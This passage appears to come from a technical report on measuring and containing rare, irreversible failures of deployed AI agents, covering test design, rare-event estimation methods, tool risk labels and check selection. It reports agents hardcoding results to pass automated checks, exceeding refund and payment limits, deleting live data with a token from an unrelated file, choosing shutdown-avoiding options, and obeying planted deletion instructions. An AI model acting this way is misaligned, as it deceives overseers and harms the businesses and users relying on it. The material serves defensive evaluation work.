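Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that testing can predict a program's reliability in use only if the test inputs are statistically representative of the inputs it will receive. They knew of no way to use results from one environment to predict reliability in another. Companies had sometimes managed to build representative tests, but doing so is probably harder for agents, whose inputs include emails, web pages and the results of their own earlier steps.

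Test environments also tend to be too simple and too stable. Bracciale and colleagues argue that a test network with a handful of services won't reveal the conflicts that cause damage on a real one, where up to a million configuration settings can interact. Rabanser and colleagues argue that a single test in a fixed environment cannot show how an agent will cope when companies move databases or software suppliers alter data formats. When they tried some of these changes, most models handled broken tools and rearranged data well, but many did worse when the researchers merely reworded the instructions. Employees in an accounts department will word their requests in many more ways than a test does.

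A model can change between testing and live use. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) found in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that one provider began serving a newer version of DeepSeek R1 under the same name on the day the newer version was released. Another service could send successive requests to copies of a model stored at different numerical precisions. A customer who had tested either model beforehand might not know that the results no longer applied.

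### Task scores ignore harmful steps

Even a representative test can miss dangerous behaviour if it scores only whether the agent finished the job. Kapoor and colleagues ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks covering coding, web browsing, scientific research and customer service, then used a language model to search the logs of some of these runs for behaviour that the scores missed. They point out that on web benchmarks, an agent that leaks a user's credit card details in a failed attempt scores zero, the same as an agent that declines to answer.

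The airline customer-service test produced several costly errors. One agent refunded $200 for a delay when its instructions allowed $100. Another charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method, although the customer's budget was $1,000. A third bought a ticket with the wrong credit card and could not reverse the payment. A score that counts these runs as ordinary failures treats them the same as a run in which the agent gave up.

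These examples all came from one agent design, and Kapoor and colleagues threw out its accuracy results after finding test questions in its instructions. The charges were still wrong despite the leak, which should have helped the agents if it had any effect. But the published list has only eight examples, too few to estimate a rate. Kapoor and colleagues also checked the log reader only for false alarms, not for bad runs it missed. People agreed with 94% of its flags in a sample of 36 flagged runs on the airline test.

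Agents can also score well on runs that should have failed. In tests of scientific programming and of reproducing published research, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their code, instead of computing them, to pass automatic checks. An invoice agent that made up missing figures and then reported that the ledger was reconciled would pass a similar check.

Levy, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *ST-WebAgentBench*, built a test that scores conduct as well as completion. It has 375 tasks in three web applications: a code repository, a shop's back office and a customer database. The tasks carry 3,057 rules between them, such as asking the user before deleting a customer record or never inventing missing data. The main measure, completion under policy, is

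CuP = (1/T) Σ Cₜ × 1[Vₜ = 0],

where T is the number of tasks, Cₜ is 1 if the agent completes task t and 0 otherwise, and Vₜ is the number of rule violations on that task. The bracketed term is 1 if there were no violations and 0 if there were any, so one violation cancels the credit for the whole task.

Three agents completed 24.3% of tasks on average, but only 15.0% without breaking a rule, so about 38% of the completed tasks included a violation. The rate of completion without a violation fell from 18.2% on tasks with one rule to 7.1% on tasks with five or more, while the overall completion rate hardly changed. Some of this drop occurs because an agent with more rules to follow has more chances to break one. The drop still matters to a company whose payments must satisfy a dozen rules at once.

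The exact percentages are out of date. All three agents ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and newer agents would probably complete many more tasks. They might not be safer, because an agent that gets further into a task also reaches more of the steps where rules apply. WebVoyager, the weakest of the three, had the smallest gap between completion and CuP, and Levy and colleagues say this is because it seldom reached those steps. CuP has the same problem as other averages, since it scores a task as zero whether the agent invented a phone number or deleted a customer record. A deployer would also need to report violations by the size of the possible loss.

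### Aiming tests at dangerous actions

A sensible tester would create situations that lead to irreversible actions rather than wait for them to arise in ordinary work. The company could write tests in which every run leads to a payment, an export or a configuration change, and start each run shortly before that step to avoid most of the 37.5 million routine actions. It could also correct the misleading averages and task scores by reporting each type of action separately and scoring harmful steps.

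Running many trials is a good way to make up for the shortage of rare actions. Kapoor and colleagues' runs cost about $1.84 each, so 3,000 trials would cost about $5,500 and 300,000 about $550,000. The larger test is expensive but possible, unlike a million years of flight. Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and that engineers can test quickly. For example, a system with one input a month and a test time of a tenth of a second could meet their one-in-a-billion requirement after 16 days of testing. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

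Someone must still decide whether each trial succeeded, and Butler and Finelli warn that this can take longer than running the trial. People cannot easily read 300,000 execution paths, so the company would probably use another AI model as the judge. If that judge misses half of the failures, finding no failures supports an upper limit on the failure rate of only 1 in 50,000, rather than 1 in 100,000.

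Aimed tests do much less to reduce the difference between test and live conditions, and can increase it. An agent that starts just before a payment works from a history the tester wrote instead of one it built up over a hundred steps. The tester also chooses which dangers to include. A tester could have included any one of the conditions that led to the PocketOS deletion, but would have had to think of the combination. If the company knows how common each situation is in live work, it can reweight the test results to match, a method related to importance sampling, but this can't estimate the failure rate in a situation that nobody tested.

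A failure in an aimed test is therefore stronger evidence than a pass. It proves that the agent can make that mistake, whereas a pass covers only the situations the tester imagined. Only live work is certain to provide a realistic mix of situations. The invoice agents would complete 300,000 irreversible actions in about 38 days, but at a failure rate of 1.9%, the company would suffer about 150 failures on the first day.

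## Estimating the probability of failures too rare to observe

A clean test record puts an upper limit on a failure rate but does not estimate the rate itself. An agent that fails once in 100,000 trials and one that fails once in ten million will both usually get through 3,000 trials without a failure, and that record would put the same limit of 0.1% on each. Developers of large models have the same problem. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6 Astra, which gives one rate as 0.0% of samples. After rounding, that could mean anything from zero to almost one in 2,000.

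Since 2025, researchers have tried to estimate the rates of rare failures from tests far too small to observe them. Some measure how close each test case came to failing and extrapolate to a larger number of cases. Others alter the model so that it fails often, then calculate how rare the same failures are in the original. Testers can also split a long task into stages and test each one separately.

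### One pass can hide a failure

A language model normally chooses each token (a word or part of a word) at random, weighted by probability, so a test case that passes once may fail on a later try. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most probable token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times, choosing tokens at random, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

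The 74% is a share of requests, not of answers. A request with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful answer has a 63% chance of producing at least one in 10,000 tries. By the same arithmetic, an automated judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would count 63% of requests as failures even for a perfectly safe model. False alarms probably don't explain the Llama result, because the same judge flagged only 17.9% of requests for Olmo. False alarms become a bigger problem as the true failure rate falls.

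An agent that pays suppliers meets nearly identical situations thousands of times, so even a small probability of failure in any one of them matters. A pass or fail result from a single run doesn't measure that probability.

### Extrapolating from the worst test cases

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from the probability p that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour. A tester can estimate p by sampling many answers to the query and counting how many show the behaviour. If the behaviour is one exact piece of text, the tester can instead calculate p from the model's token probabilities, which takes much less compute.

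The method converts each p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises with p. A probability of 0.001 has a score of −1.93, and 0.01 has a score of −1.53. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, implies that for many distributions the upper tail is close to a straight line on a log scale:

ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b, with a below zero.

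Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. In a deployment of n queries, the worst one should score near the level that a share 1/n of queries exceed. Setting S to 1/n gives

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a, and so p(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n))).

Suppose the invoice company tests its agent on 1,000 emails that ask to change bank details, and runs each one many times. The fitted line puts the chance of a wrong payment at 1 in 10,000 for an email at the top 1% mark and 1 in 1,000 at the top 0.1% mark. Then a is about −8.0 and b is about −22.4, and the line continues as follows.

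| Emails received | Forecast chance of a wrong payment on the worst one |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 178 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 49 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 18 |

The forecast is also sensitive to the invented numbers used here. If the value at the top 0.1% mark were 1 in 2,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the forecast for 100,000 emails would drop from 1 in 49 to 1 in 177. Ten points are few for fitting a line, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that chance differences between test sets affect their results.

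They tried the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From tests of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 new queries. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A simpler baseline, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was off by an average of 2.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 250. The tail method came within a factor of ten 72% of the time. It underestimated the highest p, which is the more dangerous error, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

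If the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude and the 72% within a factor of ten describe the same set of forecasts, the other 28% were off by an average factor of more than 2,000. The average error fell with larger tests, from 2.0 orders of magnitude for tests of 100 queries to 1.3 for tests of 1,000.

Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one failure when each query gets a single answer,

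1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

This matters more to the invoice company than the single worst case, because many small probabilities add up. If each of 100,000 emails has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a wrong payment, the chance of at least one wrong payment is again 63%. The average error here was 1.3, compared with 2.5 for the baseline.

The experiment closest to an agent's decisions used multiple-choice questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet received system prompts for various jobs, then chose between two actions, one of which would, for example, increase its power or keep it from being shut down. Where no prompt in the test had made the bad choice more likely than not, forecasts of the worst case were off by 0.19 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.28 for the baseline. These forecasts were accurate, but Jones and colleagues caution that a model may behave differently when it is not picking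 from a list. *DelegationBench* found a difference of this kind between how often models judged that they should ask permission and how often they actually asked.

According to *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026), this type of forecast typically overestimates the risk of failure, which is the safer error. This bias can disappear when the test misses a rare kind of input on which the system often fails. If one email in 10,000 contains a skilful forgery, a random test of 1,000 emails has a 90% chance of containing none, in which case the company would fit its line only to ordinary emails.

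### Sampling from a less safe model

Importance sampling takes the opposite approach and makes the failure common. Let p(x) now be the probability that the original model produces output x, and q(x) the probability that an altered, less safe model produces it. Let h(x) be 1 if the output is a failure and 0 otherwise. The failure probability of the original model is

P = Σ p(x) h(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x).

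The second sum is an average over outputs of the altered model, so a tester can estimate it by drawing k outputs from that model:

P̂ = (1/k) Σ w(xᵢ) h(xᵢ), where w(x) = p(x)/q(x).

Each failure counts in proportion to its weight w, which is small if the alteration made that output much more likely. The estimate is correct on average as long as the altered model can produce every failure that the original can.

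Suppose the invoice agent can respond to one particular email with two kinds of wrong payment.

| Failure | Original model, p | Altered model, q | Weight, p/q | Expected count in 500 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays the new account at once | 0.00008 | 0.16 | 0.0005 | 80 |
| Updates the supplier's record, then pays | 0.00002 | 0.10 | 0.0002 | 50 |

With the expected counts, the estimate is

P̂ = (80 × 0.0005 + 50 × 0.0002)/500 = 0.0001,

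which is the true rate. The original model would have only a 5% chance of failing even once in 500 samples. The typical error of the reweighted estimate is about 8%, and ordinary sampling would need roughly 1.5 million samples to match it.

Real savings are much smaller, because a model can fail in a huge number of ways with very different weights. Angell and colleagues altered their models by steering, which means changing a model's internal activity as it runs. They compared this activity on harmful and harmless requests, found a direction associated with refusing, and partly removed it. To keep the weights from varying too much, they could also blend in the original model's probabilities or return to the original model after the first few tokens. Their method matched the estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and it could estimate probabilities of around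 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

The evidence is weakest for the rarest failures. Angell and colleagues checked their results against 10,000 ordinary samples per request, in which a failure with a probability of 1 in 10,000 should appear only once on average. The comparison is therefore little help in judging the accuracy of estimates below that level.

They also found that an estimate for one request is a poor guide to the risk from a reworded version. They had another model write 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, without trying to make them more effective. Rewording one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes raised Llama's estimated chance of a harmful answer from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. In a sample of 100 requests, Llama gave a harmful answer within 100 tries to 11% of the originals, but to 61% when each request was replaced with its worst rewording. The invoice company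 would need to estimate the probability for many wordings of the same email and average the results.

### When the altered model fails in the wrong ways

Reweighting can give very inaccurate estimates if the altered model's failures differ from the original's. In the invoice example, suppose the alteration leaves the chance of paying at once at only 0.00001, while the other failure keeps its probability of 0.10. Each sample of paying at once then has a weight of 8. In 99.5% of batches of 500 samples, paying at once won't appear, and the estimate will be about 0.00002, a fifth of the true rate. If it appears once, the estimate jumps to about 0.016, 160 times the true rate. The estimates are still correct on average, although almost none of them is close to the true rate.

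Reichherzer and colleagues observed this in practice. They trained the model Qwen3-8B to write more secure code, then reversed and exaggerated the effect of that training until insecure code became common. From each batch of 1,024 samples they made two estimates of the original failure rate. One used reweighting. The other measured how quickly the logarithm of the failure rate was changing with α, the strength of the reversal, and followed that slope back from the altered model to the original at strength β:

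ln P(β) ≈ ln P(α) + (β − α) × slope.

They compared the slope and reweighting estimates with direct counts from much larger samples. Of the 41 slope estimates, 37 were within a factor of three. Reweighting was often more accurate, but in the three cases where the altered model reproduced few or none of the original's insecure programs, its estimates were 77 times too low, 24 times too low and 11 times too high. The slope method was close in two of those cases and about eight times too low in the other. A tester cannot tell in advance which situation applies, because finding out requires the large direct count that these methods are meant to avoid. A large disagreement between the two estimates is at least a warning sign.

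### Training a model to fail

Steering has another limitation for rare failures, which is that the tester needs examples of the behaviour to find the direction. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, avoid this by training a copy of the model to fail. Their analysis splits the error of a reweighted estimate into two parts. If r is the altered model's failure rate and N the number of samples, the variance is

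Var(P̂) = (P²/N) × [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r].

The first term is large when the altered model seldom fails. The second is large when its mix of failures differs from the original model's, a difference that χ² measures. In the successful version of the invoice example, the two terms are about 2.8 and 0.6. In the unsuccessful version, they are 9 and about 64,000. The comparable figure for ordinary sampling is about 10,000, so sampling from a badly altered model can be worse than sampling from the original.

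Iterative Unalignment trains the copy in repeated rounds. In each round the copy generates a batch of outputs, and the training adjusts its weights to increase

S − λR,

averaged over the batch. S is a signal that rises as the model moves towards the failure, such as the log probability of a particular word. R measures how far the copy's token probabilities have moved from the original's. The method raises λ when the importance weights become too uneven and lowers it when they are steady. After training, fresh outputs from the copy supply the estimate.

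S does not have to define the failure exactly. For an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes data, Yang and colleagues suggest rewarding the delete command. Many attempts would lack the permissions and cause no harm, but those attempts only waste samples. Leaving some of the ways the failure can happen out of S is worse. For example, a signal based on one delete command could miss an agent's tendency to overwrite the same data.

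The method can estimate much lower probabilities than steering has. Yang and colleagues tested it on 319 events in two small models, GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma-2, with probabilities down to about one in a billion. For one set of ten events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, they needed about 1,100 samples to get within a factor of ten 95% of the time, compared with about 92 million for ordinary sampling. Including training, the method reduced computing time for events in this range by an average factor of more than 800.

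Training takes more work than it saves for more common events. Estimating the probability of one event, about 1 in 400, took roughly 60 times as much work this way as by ordinary sampling. The method also saved less work when the event was more complicated. For the rarest of the events that required three words in any order, with a probability of about 1 in 270,000, ordinary sampling would take 11 times as much work in total.

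These events were also far simpler than an agent's mistake. In most, a particular word appeared in a text of at most 50 tokens, and in others, a text crossed a threshold on a profanity classifier. Yang and colleagues chose words because they could calculate the true probabilities precisely from the model's token probabilities, which nobody can do for an event such as "the agent leaks a customer's records". The results are good evidence that the statistical method works for one-in-a-billion events, but not that a tester can write a suitable S for a real failure.

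Some methods avoid training. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) adapts techniques from statistical physics to explore outputs near the rare event. When Yang and colleagues ran that approach on their word events, it found no examples of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000. They were comparing it with their own rival method, but they gave it somewhat more computing time.

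### Splitting a long task into stages

Some failures take several steps. To leak a customer database, for example, an agent might have to find a credential, open the database, copy the records and send them out. If each step is unlikely, the agent will almost never reach the end in a test of the whole task. A tester can instead start the agent at each step, see whether it completes that step, and combine the results.

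*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates how likely an agent could still be to complete a task if it never gets past any step when the steps are tested separately. If there are four steps with ten tests each, and the agent has the same probability p of passing each step, the chance that it fails all 40 tests is (1 − p)⁴⁰. Setting this to 0.025, for 97.5% confidence, gives p = 8.8%. The chance of passing all four steps in a row is then at most p⁴, or about 1 in 16,600, and this limit still holds if the probabilities differ between steps. If all 40 tests had covered the whole task instead, and the agent had failed every one, they would have shown only that its chance of completing the task was below 8.8%.

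The risk over many attempts depends on what a failed attempt erases. Let k be the number of steps and B the number of attempts, where each try at one step counts as an attempt. When the risk is small, the probability of completing the task is approximately

B × pᵏ if every failure sends the agent back to the start, and

(Bp)ᵏ/k! if the agent keeps every step it has passed.

With four steps, p = 0.001 and 100 attempts, the first formula gives 1 in 10 billion and the second about 4 in a million.

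Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues applied their analysis to published tests in which Google's Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten runs at each of four steps. If a failure erases all progress, these results support a claim that the risk is at most 1% over 169 attempts, or over 185 with a more exact computer-assisted calculation. If the agent keeps its progress, they support that claim for only ten attempts.

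Many working agents are closer to the second case because they keep files, notes and open sessions from one attempt to the next. For example, an agent that has saved a password does not need to find it again. If the deployer wiped the agent's workspace and revoked any credentials it had obtained after each failed attempt, the same tests could support a stronger claim.

All of this assumes that at every point in live use, whatever has happened before, the agent's chance of passing the next step is no higher than in the tests. The tests don't check this assumption, and a shared cause can break it. Suppose that in 1% of sessions a prompt injection leads the agent to treat sending data out as authorised, and it then passes every step, while in all other sessions it passes none. Fresh tests of two steps would each give a rate of 1%, and multiplying them would give 1 in 10,000, but the true risk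 is 1 in 100. Butler and Finelli warned against the same mistake with separate versions of a program.

The calculation also assumes that the listed steps are the only route to the harm. A tester listing the steps to a deletion beforehand could easily have missed that an agent might use a token from an unrelated file, as the PocketOS agent did.

### From text outputs to agents

In principle, importance sampling extends from a single answer to a whole execution path. The probability of a path is the product of the model's probabilities for its own outputs and the environment's probabilities for the results that come back. If the original and altered models run in the same environment, the environment's part cancels when one divides p by q. Only the model's outputs remain:

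w(path) = Π p(outputᵢ | earlier steps)/q(outputᵢ | earlier steps).

Angell and colleagues gave a similar formula for conversations with several turns but did not test it. Their experiments used single questions and models that do not reason before answering.

The main difficulty is length, because the weight is a product over every token and small differences compound. If the altered model gives each token 1% less probability than the original, the weight is 1.7 after 50 tokens and about 7 × 10²¹ after 5,000. In practice the altered model makes some tokens less probable and others more, so the differences partly cancel, but the weights still tend to become more uneven as the path grows. An invoice task of 125 tool calls could easily exceed 5,000 tokens, which is a hundred times the longest output that Yang and colleagues tested.

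It might be more practical to estimate the probability of failure at only the last decision. The company could replay real execution paths up to the point of payment and estimate, for each one, the probability that the next tool call names the wrong account. A payment request may be only a few dozen tokens long, although any reasoning the model writes first would add to that. Software could check the account number against the supplier's record, so the tester would not need an AI judge, which would have its own false alarm rate. With a judge, reweighting estimates how often the judge flags an output, which can differ from how often the output is wrong. If the true error rate is 1 in 100,000 and the judge wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 outputs, even a perfect estimate of the flag rate will be about eleven times the true error rate.

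This approach would still miss mistakes made earlier on the path. If the agent has already saved the wrong bank details in the supplier's record, the payment will match the record and pass. The approach would also cover only the kinds of history that the company has recorded, so it would miss a new type of forgery, as would a forecast based on the same records. Jones and colleagues did not study changes between test and deployment, and they note that attackers may adapt their queries to the model. Their forecasts went no further than a thousand times the size of the test.

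Steering and Iterative Unalignment require access to the model's weights, and Reichherzer and colleagues' method requires the token probabilities of two versions of the model. A company that rents a model over the internet usually has neither, so it would have to rely on the developer to make the estimates or use a model with open weights.

Extrapolation needs only repeated outputs, but running 1,000 situations 100 times each would cost $184,000 at the $1.84 per run in Kapoor and colleagues' tests. This is a third of the cost of the 300,000 direct trials that could show a failure rate below 1 in 100,000. A situation with a failure probability much below 1 in 100 will usually show no failures in 100 runs, so the company might not find ten situations with failures to fit a line to. Jones and colleagues suggest saving runs by stopping early on situations that are unlikely to be among the ten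 worst. The company could then use those runs on the emails that look most dangerous.

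## Identifying high-consequence actions and deciding how closely to check them

Focusing on the most dangerous actions makes both testing and checking live work practical. If the invoice company's employees spent one minute approving each of its agents' million daily actions, the company would need more than 2,000 people working eight hours a day. Approving only the 8,000 irreversible actions would take 17 people. O'Reilly's *fast paths and slow paths* argues that checking every step either makes a system unusably slow or leads teams to quietly bypass the checks. It recommends letting routine, reversible steps run within preset limits and stopping only steps that are irreversible or reach outside systems or sensitive data. The article offers no measurements and does not settle how to sort the actions, which is the harder problem.

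### Building an inventory

An inventory lists every tool an agent can call and what each one can change. It should cover everything the agent can reach, not just the tools its task requires. The PocketOS agent, for example, deleted a database with an access token from an unrelated file. A tool that can run any command, such as a database console, needs either a separate entry for each kind of command or a single entry that assumes the most harmful one.

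Part of the invoice company's inventory might look like this:

| Tool | What it can change | Reversibility class | What makes a call more serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query the ledger | Nothing | Read-only | Many records, or confidential ones |
| Edit a supplier's record | Where later payments go | Reversible until the next payment | A change to bank details |
| Change a database setting | How every connected program runs | Reversible | A live system instead of a test copy |
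| Send an email | What outsiders know | Irreversible | An outside recipient, an attachment |
| Release a bank transfer | The company's money | Irreversible | A large amount, a new account |

The last column matters because the same tool can make both trivial and disastrous calls. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, a proposed method for choosing how closely to check each tool call, score the consequence of a call as

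consequence = base severity × scope, limited to the range from 0 to 1.

Base severity is a fixed score for the tool, based on facts an auditor can confirm, such as whether the tool can write data or transfer value. Scope depends on the call, including the number of records, the amount of money and how hard the action would be to reverse. Suppose the company gives bank transfers a base severity of 0.5. A $400 payment to a long-standing supplier might have a scope of 0.1, for a consequence of 0.05. A $40,000 payment to an account added yesterday might have a scope of 1.9, for a consequence of 0.95.

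The upper limit makes very large losses hard to score. If a score of 1 stands for $50,000, a $5 million payment gets the same score as a $50,000 one. If it stands for $5 million, a $40,000 payment scores only 0.008 on a proportional scale, which is lower than the score for many lookups. A separate rule requiring approval for anything above a certain amount would avoid the problem.

The software that calculates the score should also look up the facts itself. The PocketOS agent was working in a test environment when it deleted live data, so a score based on the agent's own account of its task would have been far too low.

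### Labels supplied by the tool's maker

Many tools come with labels describing their effects. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting language models to outside tools. It lets the program that offers the tools, called a server, attach four yes-or-no labels to each one.

| Label | Question it answers | Assumed answer if missing |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | No |
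| destructiveHint | Can it destroy something, rather than only add to it? | Yes |
| idempotentHint | Is it safe to repeat the same call? | No |
| openWorldHint | Does it deal with outside systems or people? | Yes |

An application might use a tool's labels to skip confirmation for a read-only tool and show a warning before a destructive one. But the labels are only hints, and the standard, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), requires applications to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The standard's maintainers point out in a blog post (Model Context Protocol, 2026) that a server can claim a tool is read-only and delete the user's files anyway. They recommend network controls or an isolated environment for anyone who needs a guarantee that a tool can't send data out.

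An honest maker can also get a label wrong for a particular customer. The maintainers note that "outside" might mean beyond one computer or beyond a company's network. The maker of a database tool doesn't know whether the customer will connect it to live data. The labels also describe tools rather than individual calls, so a tool that makes payments has the same labels whether it sends $4 or $40,000. A working group is considering whether applications should evaluate some labels each time a tool is called.

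Many tools have no labels. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found none on 58.8% of 2,766 tools from the protocol's official registry. In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) examined 98,291 tools on remote servers and found no labels on 26.0%. However, one publisher supplied 45% of those tools and labelled all of them from what looks like a template. Without that publisher's tools, the unlabelled share was 47.2%. Only 3.1% of the 98,291 tools were labelled destructive. By comparison, Waghmare and Sufi judged 21.5% of the tools in their own registry irreversible, although the two collections differ.

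*When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counts a tool as destructive if it could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. From a sample of 1,000 code repositories, it estimates that 70% of destructive tools have neither a destructive label nor their own confirmation step, with a wide uncertainty range of 43% to 88%. Another 20% have only the label. About 9% have a confirmation step that the model can satisfy by itself, usually by setting an argument such as "confirm" to true. Yao and colleagues planted instructions to delete a stored note through such a tool, without mentioning the argument. The models that tried to obey succeeded in 127 of 169 attempts, so an inventory should not count this kind of confirmation as a safeguard.

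The protocol's defaults treat every unlabelled tool as destructive, so missing labels would only cause inconvenience if applications followed those defaults. In practice, most applications ignore the labels. Yao and colleagues examined 41 open-source applications and development kits. They found that 32 had no approval step by default, and that a destructive label made no difference in 39 of the 41. They then paired each destructive tool in their sample with each of the 25 finished applications. In 60.7% of pairs, the tool could run without anyone's approval. That share would fall to 5.4% if every application asked for approval before running any tool not labelled read-only or non-destructive. The remaining pairs involve destructive tools that are wrongly labelled read-only or non-destructive.

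Asking that often would burden users. Among tools that looked suspicious but turned out not to be destructive, the share of pairs in which the user gets a question would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. These percentages weight every pair equally, so they don't show how many extra questions a user would see in a day. A company could avoid many of the questions by labelling harmless tools itself.

A deployer can more safely rely on software that reads the labels and blocks calls based on them than on showing the labels to the model. In *CAREFUL-BENCH*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) added accurate labels to the descriptions of 128 functions, without telling the models to use them. None of the eight models completed measurably more or fewer tasks. The number of destructive calls that nobody had requested fell slightly for three models and rose for five. Seven of the eight were small open models, so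 larger ones might respond differently.

### Working out what a tool does

A company that can't rely on a maker's labels can infer a tool's effects from its description, its code or its behaviour. Descriptions are the easiest to get and are often wrong. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to compare the descriptions of 19,200 tools with their code. They found mismatches in 9.93% of the tools, and 35% of the 2,214 servers had at least one mismatched tool. According to its description, one tool would ask for the user's approval before submitting an order to a financial exchange, but its code submitted the order directly. Another was described as converting PDF files locally but uploaded them to an outside service.

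Many of the mismatches were less serious, such as a vague description or a promised feature that doesn't exist. About a quarter were undeclared side effects, or roughly 2.5% of all the tools. The comparison method seems reliable. On a test set of real tools, 96% of the mismatches it reported were genuine, and it found 97% of those present. But it needs the source code, which a company that pays for access to a remote service often doesn't have.

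Babu and Iyer (2026), in *Contract2Tool*, had language models infer what each of 100 invented tools requires, what it produces and whether its risk is low, medium or high. The models identified the requirements almost perfectly from documentation, but they assigned the right risk level just 67% of the time, compared with 63% when they saw only the tool's name. Babu and Iyer note that risk may depend on the user's intentions, permissions and company policy. A tool's documentation rarely covers these, which may account for some of the errors.

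Adding execution traces, which record the state before and after each call, helped the models work out what a tool produces. Agents then completed 98% of tasks with the inferred descriptions and 99% with handwritten ones. A task can succeed whatever risk levels its tools are assigned, so these completion rates don't show that the risk levels were good enough. The traces came mostly from successful runs in a simulated environment, and Babu and Iyer warn that real traces may miss rare behaviour. They recommend that people review the results for tools that send, delete or share things.

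Kovalenko and Redchych classified functions by running them rather than reading about them. They tested 128 functions from simulated services, including a file system, a trading account and a travel agency, calling each from many starting states and comparing the state before and after. They classified a function as a write if any successful call changed something, which gave 79 reads and 49 writes. They also repeated each write to see whether a second identical call changed anything further. Deleting a file was safe to repeat because the second attempt fails harmlessly, but the first can destroy the only copy, so the repeatability label does not indicate how much damage a function can do.

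Deciding whether a write was destructive still required judgement. Two people and two language models independently labelled the 49 writes, and all four agreed on 38. They disagreed about whether overwriting a file counts as deletion and whether filing a support ticket counts as reaching another person. Kovalenko and Redchych classified a function as destructive if any of the four labelled it that way, which gave 24 destructive functions.

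Trial runs work best in a simulator, where the researchers can see the whole state and nobody loses money. On live systems, a company could compare snapshots of its own database but not of a supplier's inbox. Trial runs can also miss rare behaviour. If a tool changes nothing in 20 independent trial calls, it could still change something in up to 14% of similar calls, at 95% confidence.

The methods fail in different ways, so a company could combine them and use the most cautious result until a person has reviewed the tool. The company would need to repeat this process when a tool changes. MCP lets a server change its list of tools, and an update can change what a tool does without changing its name.

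### Triggered effects and small payments that add up

Some actions look harmless because the damage happens in another system. Suppose the invoice agent changes one line in a file of payment settings and keeps a copy of the old line. The inventory lists this as a reversible edit. But another program monitors the file and installs every new version on the live payment system within a minute. By the time someone restores the old line, the system may have paid 200 invoices on the wrong terms.

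Trofimov and Novikov explain that an agent can miss this because a request that looks like one operation to the agent may be a long series of operations for the service that receives it. The agent can't see how far the series extends.

The inventory can account for automatic effects by recording what each file, database table or code branch triggers. Each action would then get the score of the most serious effect it can trigger. An edit to a branch that deploys automatically would score as a deployment, while the same edit to a test branch would score as an edit. The company can find many of these triggers in the settings of its deployment and scheduling software. It could look for others by searching its logs for changes to live systems that regularly follow an agent's edits.

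Small payments can also add up, as the accounting agent's $3.33 calls did. If the company requires approval for payments above $10,000, an agent can still send $40,000 to the wrong account in 100 payments of $400. Scope should therefore depend on running totals, such as the total paid to one account today, as well as the current amount. The *CASEL* formula allows this because scope can depend on the task's history.

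Checking each payment against a running total can fail to prevent overspending when payments happen at the same time. Trofimov and Novikov give the example of an agent that books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel in parallel on a €1,500 budget. Each booking is within the budget, but together they exceed it. The agent cancels the hotel and is left with a flight it can't refund. If the software compared each booking with the total already spent, both could pass because neither payment had gone through yet.

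The software could instead reserve the €900 before sending the first request, which would leave only €600 and block the hotel booking. The traveller would still have a flight and nowhere to stay, so the agent should get both prices before buying either. When the danger comes from a particular sequence of steps, checking totals doesn't help, and the software needs a path policy.

### How CASEL chooses a check

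Once each call has a score, the company must decide which check it warrants. CASEL picks the check with the lowest sum of remaining expected harm and checking cost. For check m, the total is

J(m) = γ(m) × p × c + λ × k(m) + μ × q(m),

where p is the estimated probability that the action is wrong and c is its consequence. The factor γ(m) is the share of the risk that remains after the check. A check that removes 85% of errors has a γ of 0.15. The computing cost is k(m), the burden on people is q(m), and λ and μ convert those costs to the same scale as harm.

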